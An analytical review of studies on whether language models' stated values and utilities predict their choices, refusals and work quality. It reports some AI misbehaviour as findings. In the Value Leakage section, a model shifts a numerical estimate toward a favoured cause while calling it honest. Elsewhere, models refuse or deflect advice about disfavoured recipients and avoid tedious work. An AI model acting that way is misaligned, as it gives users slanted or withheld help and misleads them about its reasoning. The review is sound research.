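GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose the action that expressed the value, whatever it had said about that value. About 78% of its choices would have matched its stated values even if the two were unrelated. For GPT-4o mini, the figure is about 71%, so its stated values were considerably more informative.

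These differences could easily produce a false result in a test of certainty. If a model is more certain when it agrees with a value than when it disagrees, its choices would match its stated values more often on the items it is certain about, but only because it tends to choose actions that express a value. A fair test would compare certain and uncertain items separately for values the model accepts and values it rejects. The b₀ term in the regression serves the same purpose by accounting for a general tendency to choose one kind of action.

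Shen, Clark and Mitra's data could be used to measure certainty, although they did not do this themselves. Each model rated every value under eight prompts, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers averaged the eight ratings and reduced the result to agree or disagree. The distance of the average from the middle of the scale could measure extremity, and the spread of the eight ratings could measure certainty. Both could then enter the same regression, with enough items to detect a small effect. Some of the spread would come from differences between the prompts, since some asked directly about a value and others described a person who held it.

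The paper's second measure, the distance between the average rating and the average choice, cannot replace this test because it can make a mildly held value look like a poor predictor even when every choice matches the value. For example, if a model's agreement with a value is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it always chooses the action expressing that value, the distance is 0.4.

### Agreement across eleven wordings

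*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) reports a figure that resembles certainty. The study asked models 23 general questions about matters such as fairness, risk and moral dilemmas, each in eleven wordings. A model's stated preference was the share of wordings in which it picked the same principle. For example, GPT-4.1 supported paying employees according to their contribution in ten of the eleven. Its revealed preference was the share of choices that followed the same principle in a set of concrete cases, 124 in all. The two shares differed by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

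Gu and colleagues used these shares to measure the difference, but did not test whether near-unanimous preferences predicted choices better. Their measure is unsuitable for testing this because it penalises consistent answers. Suppose a model follows a principle in half of the concrete cases. The difference is 0.5 if it endorsed the principle in all eleven wordings, but only about 0.05 if it endorsed it in six. The more consistent statement therefore counts as the worse match, even though the model's choices are the same.

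A model can endorse a principle consistently across wordings and still not follow it in concrete cases. On one of the risk questions, GPT-4.1's difference was 1, the maximum, which is possible only if the model endorsed the same principle every time it picked one in the general question and never followed it in the concrete cases. A single question is weak evidence of how often this happens, and 23 questions are too few to estimate a moderating effect unless it is very large.

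Some of the differences may also come from poorly matched questions. In one example, GPT-4.1 said that it was morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car away from five pedestrians when this would hit one person, but not when it would hit two. Gu and colleagues count the choice not to swerve as a deviation, although the general question was only about sacrificing one life. Another general question is whether people put physical attractiveness above financial success when choosing a partner, while in the concrete cases the model plays "Peter" or "Kate" and says which of two people it likes. The general question is about how people behave, so the model's answer need not reflect its own values.

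Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, even though the prompts required a choice. Gu and colleagues therefore left it out of the comparison, although it chose sides in the concrete cases. Leaving it out was reasonable for their purpose, but a test of whether certainty affects how well stated values predict choices needs models and questions with both weak and strong stated commitments. Otherwise certainty varies too little to show an effect.

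### Choices on paper as statements

A choice in a written dilemma is itself a kind of statement. When a model playing an AI system that monitors a clinical trial picks "Action 1", it is answering another question about values, and no real trial is affected. Preference tuning that shapes how the model describes its values can also shape this answer. If strongly stated values predicted such choices well, that could mean the model talks about those values consistently, but it would not show that the model would act on them.

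The question format can also make a model look more or less consistent than it is. Its answers to two multiple-choice tests can agree because of a habit, such as favouring one option label, although most of these studies swapped the options in at least one part. If the two tests use different formats, its answers can differ even when its leaning is the same.

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* shows that the values a model appears to favour can depend heavily on the format of its answers. The study inferred how strongly models favoured 301 values from their choices in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. The models were then asked to write several arguments about the same dilemmas, starting with those for their most important values, and a second set of preferences was inferred from the order. The two sets correlated only weakly in five tuned models, and the correlation changed with the number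 of arguments requested. Both sets came from written answers to the same dilemmas, so a gap between stated and revealed preferences is not necessarily a gap between what a model says and what it does.

The method estimated the strength of each preference from the model's choices, along with the uncertainty of that estimate, but the comparison used only the strength. The uncertainty would be a poor measure of the model's certainty, because it shrinks as a value appears in more dilemmas. A value that appears in hundreds of dilemmas can have a precise estimate even if the model chooses it only about half the time.

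## Whether strong preferences change the work a model does

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether seven models do better work when good work would bring about an outcome they prefer, and found no reliable effect. This is a harder test than a written dilemma. Other recent studies found that preferences do predict a model's advice, its refusals and the tasks it picks.

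### From choice probabilities to utility gaps

Zhou and Ackerman first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes from four areas: saving people of a given religion, saving people of a given nationality, saving animals, and enacting policies. They used these choices to estimate each outcome's utility, a number that is higher the more the model favours that outcome.

Their method, a Thurstonian model, treats each utility as an average with random noise around it. A language model picks whichever outcome has the higher value on that occasion, so the probability of choosing outcome i over outcome j is:

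P(i over j) = Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

Here u is an outcome's average utility, σ is the standard deviation of its noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance into a probability. The Elo ratings in several other studies serve the same purpose with a different curve, where d is the difference between two ratings:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The table converts choice probabilities into both kinds of gap, assuming that the noise in each utility has a standard deviation of 1.

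| Probability of choosing i over j | Utility gap | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 70 |
| 0.76 | 1.00 | 200 |
| 0.94 | 2.20 | 478 |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 798 |

The pairs of outcomes in the main experiment had an average utility gap of 2.18, and the largest gap was 4.23. On the same assumption, the models would choose the favoured outcome about 94% of the time at the average gap and 99.9% at the largest. Both probabilities would be higher with less noise.

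The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices that Zhou and Ackerman had left out of the estimation, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was at least 88.9% for every combination of model and area. For each model, the utility of saving more members of the same group was almost always higher than that of saving fewer.

However, a large gap is not quite the same as a high token probability. Zhou and Ackerman collected the choices at a temperature of 0, which hides how narrowly a model favored one outcome over another. The size of a gap therefore depends on how consistently the two outcomes won or lost against all the others. If a model compared 150 countries in pairs and always chose the higher-ranked one, but with only a slightly higher token probability, the estimated preferences between countries far apart in the ranking would still look nearly certain.

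### A writing competition with a promised outcome

Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and Chinese-to-English translations. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. For each comparison, the model wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. The task was otherwise identical.

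Three other language models judged which text was better, without seeing the promised outcome. They judged each pair in both orders and decided by majority vote. Of the 8,400 pairs, 3,865 had a winner, and the win rates leave out ties.

Zhou and Ackerman also made several comparisons that did not use the models' own rankings, to check that the models could vary the quality of their writing and that the judges could detect it:

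| Prompt | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Highly ranked outcome | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Request for maximum effort | No such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

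Promising the models an outcome they ranked highly made almost no difference to their work. Adding a request for more effort to the prompt about the children's hospital made a large difference, so the models had plenty of room to improve on their usual work.

The average is stronger evidence than the results for individual models. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit from highly ranked outcomes, but each had only about 140 pairs with a winner, so after correcting for 28 tests, a win rate had to reach roughly 64% to count as clear. The request for effort reached that rate in 25 combinations.

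A request for effort made incident reports about 66 words longer on average, while a highly ranked outcome added fewer than two words. A small effect is most plausible for grant abstracts. Those written for highly ranked outcomes were about five words longer and won 53.8% of the time, but neither result was reliable after correction for the number of comparisons.

*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, reports that a strong request for effort did not improve scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding. Zhou and Ackerman therefore used writing tasks, where such a request did improve scores. They also tested promised outcomes on coding problems, and the models solved 57.7% of them for highly ranked outcomes and 59.5% for low-ranked ones. This result adds little evidence, because if a direct request for effort doesn't improve scores on a test, a promised outcome is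 unlikely to.

### Whether larger gaps had more effect

Even if preferences have no effect on average, the strongest ones might. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the text for the favoured outcome won more often as the utility gap grew. Each additional unit of utility multiplied the odds of winning by 1.03 (95% interval 0.93 to 1.14). If the win rate were 50% at the smallest gap in the data (0.31), it would be about 53% at the largest (4.23), with an interval from 43% to 63%. They found no sign that strong preferences matter more, but the result doesn't rule out a moderate increase.

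Among ten groups of pairs sorted by gap, the group with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, at 57.3%. The post attributes this to policies alone, particularly to worse writing for policies the models ranked low. Favoured policies did not produce better writing than prompts that promised nothing. The lowest-ranked policies included a nationwide ban on abortion and wider use of the death penalty. Harmful outcomes, such as research on weapons that target ethnic groups, also made the writing worse. Training to avoid harm could explain both results without a general tendency to work harder for preferred outcomes.

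### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured several kinds of behaviour in the same models. They asked five leading models which donation recipient they preferred in every possible pair from a list of 72. Each model answered five times per pair at a temperature of 1, with little or no reasoning. The resulting rankings correlated at .91 or .92 with the models' direct rankings of 36 of the recipients.

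In separate conversations, the models advised a user on which of two recipients to donate to. Rankings based on this advice correlated between .94 and .98 with the models' own preferences. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were between .80 and .91. The prompt for choosing between two recipients described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

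Models also refused more often to give advice involving recipients they ranked low, with correlations from .57 to .83. In three of the models, at least 96% of refusals involving the most preferred recipients described the donation as a personal decision, compared with 51% to 61% for the least preferred. The refusals therefore varied with the models' preferences, though a single refusal might look neutral.

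The effect on accuracy was much weaker. Slama and colleagues asked each model factual yes-or-no questions about short passages and told it that correct answers would help the user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was less accurate for them, and two showed no clear relationship. The correlations in the first two models were .55 and .64, but the differences in accuracy were tiny. In one of these models, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. The correlations could still be high because averaging over 9,427 questions removes most of the noise from each recipient's score.

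Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required web searches, programming or computer security skills. They tested only the five most preferred and five least preferred recipients on 69 tasks, so they could have missed a small effect. They suggest that training to be helpful may outweigh preferences when a task is meant to help a user. Alternatively, the preferences may be associations learned in training that produce consistent rankings but have little influence on behaviour.

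### Choosing a task and then doing it

Preferences could also affect which work a model does, rather than how well it does it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models pairs of tasks and told them to name their choice on the first line, then do that task. The tasks included converting temperatures, answering questions and starting professional assignments. For the professional assignments, the researchers cut off each reply after 300 tokens, without telling the models about the limit beforehand.

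Many of the preferences were strong. A model's most and least preferred types of question were usually more than 600 Elo points apart, and a gap of 600 points corresponds to choosing the favoured type about 97% of the time. Nearly every model's favourite questions were designed by the researchers to produce the kind of text models write when they can choose any subject, so what models wrote freely helped to predict which questions they would choose to answer. All 20 models tended to avoid questions that required an ethical judgment.

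More capable models were also more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious than when it was creative. A preference for short answers alone cannot explain this, because Wang and colleagues compared tasks of similar output length.

A choice is more consequential than a survey answer when the model has to do the task it chooses. But the model still picks between two options on the first line of its reply, and some models strongly favoured the option in one position. Wang and colleagues removed the average position effect from their Elo ratings. They did not test whether models did better work on the tasks they preferred.

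In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated their motivation for each task in one session, then chose between two tasks in another and carried out the one they picked. The larger the difference in ratings, the more likely they were to choose the higher-rated task. When a model saw a pair twice and chose the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average. When its choice changed, the ratings did not differ reliably.

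This is a closer match than promising an outcome for writing an essay, because the rating and the choice both concern doing a particular task. The post on Zhou and Ackerman's study also notes that a rating of motivation may partly be the model's prediction of how well it will perform, whereas their experiment kept the task fixed and changed only what success would bring.

### Preferences that form during reasoning

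A model's preference between actions can also change while it reasons. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in a simple game where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. These decisions have correct answers and do not involve values, but the researchers could measure the probability of each of the four possible moves throughout the model's reasoning.

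The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. The probability of its eventual move averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the final quarter. Some of this rise is unavoidable, since the researchers tracked whichever move the model ended up choosing, but the preferred move also typically stopped changing about halfway through, after an average of six changes. The probability rose before the reasoning had mentioned a decision, so the model was not just repeating a move it had already named.

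Okcu and colleagues also estimated how far each move departed from the best one, given the model's apparent beliefs about its position and the value it seemed to place on reaching different positions. They call this the belief-action gap, and it fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, even though their estimates of the model's beliefs became less precise. Reasoning thus seemed to make the moves more consistent with the model's values and beliefs without making the beliefs more certain. The size of this change is uncertain because the estimated values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves.

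The reasoning text strongly influenced the choice. When the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision, the forced move tended to follow it. A preference measured before reasoning may therefore differ from the one that guides the action, which is another reason to average over reasoning traces. This difference does not explain Zhou and Ackerman's main result, since their models did not reason before writing. When Zhou and Ackerman repeated the essay task with reasoning turned on, they again found no benefit from preferred outcomes.

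### Measuring certainty for each item

Among the studies that tested whether strong values affect a model's work, Zhou and Ackerman came closest to measuring certainty item by item. They compared the utility gap between each pair of outcomes with the quality of the two texts written for that pair. But the gap measures only how strongly a model favours one outcome over the other. Without a separate measure of certainty, they could not run the moderation test.

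Slama and colleagues asked about each pair five times but combined the answers into one rating per recipient, rather than calculating how often the answers agreed. Wang and colleagues defined the strength of a preference as how far its estimated probability was from 0.5, but used averages to compare models. They did not test whether a strong preference between two tasks predicted anything about the work that followed.

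*Motivation in Large Language Models* compared individual pairs, using two repeated choices as a rough measure of consistency. Two choices are too few to tell a firm preference from a weak one, since a model that picked at random would make the same choice half the time. *Social Priors* (2026) uses a more precise method, with the same kind of task choice as Wang and colleagues, but reads the probability of each option from the first token, with the options presented in both orders. Okcu and colleagues also measured probabilities for each decision, but only for moves in a game.

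### Why the promised outcomes made no difference

One possible explanation is that some preferences appear only when a model has to compare two options. Zhou and Ackerman required the models to pick an outcome, whereas the models in Mahajan and colleagues' study often stayed neutral when they could. This is more plausible than the rankings being meaningless artefacts of the questionnaire, because random answers could not produce such accurate predictions of new choices, and the preferences in Slama and colleagues' study carried over to advice and refusals.

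Zhou and Ackerman favour the explanation that the preferences are real but do not motivate the models. Their comparisons support this, because the models could write better texts and did so when asked. They go further in the post and conclude that seemingly harmful preferences found in this way are probably not a safety concern. That does not follow, because a model that ranks some nationalities above others could give biased advice without ever working harder for the people it favours.

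There is also evidence that promised outcomes can affect a model's work. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user had made a bet and would donate to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate passed a threshold. Most models' estimates shifted towards the good cause. In one case, an estimate above 40 million would have sent the money to the bad cause, and Claude Opus 4.6 gradually lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while describing its answer as honest. In a smaller exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

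These results fit best with a third explanation, that the preference and the behaviour in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment did not correspond closely enough. They asked a model which of two outcomes it preferred, but in the writing task they showed it only one and measured the quality of a text on an unrelated subject. By the rule of matching specificity, this should be a weak test. In Slama and colleagues' study, the relationship was strongest for advice about the same recipients, weaker for refusals and almost absent for accuracy. In the giraffe task, the model's answer directly determined where the money went.

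Harmful outcomes changed the quality of the writing in the same competition, so poor matching is not a complete explanation. A comment on the post suggested that the models ignored the promises because they recognised the competition as fake. The effect of harmful outcomes is evidence against this too, but it is not conclusive, because a model trained to avoid harm might be cautious about a dangerous request even if it doubted that the request was real.

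A closer test would ask a model which of two outcomes it would write the better essay for, repeat the question many times with the outcomes in both orders, and then compare essays written for each. If even near-unanimous answers failed to predict which essay was better, poor matching would no longer be a good explanation. That would strengthen the case that models can state firm preferences between outcomes without those preferences affecting how well they work.
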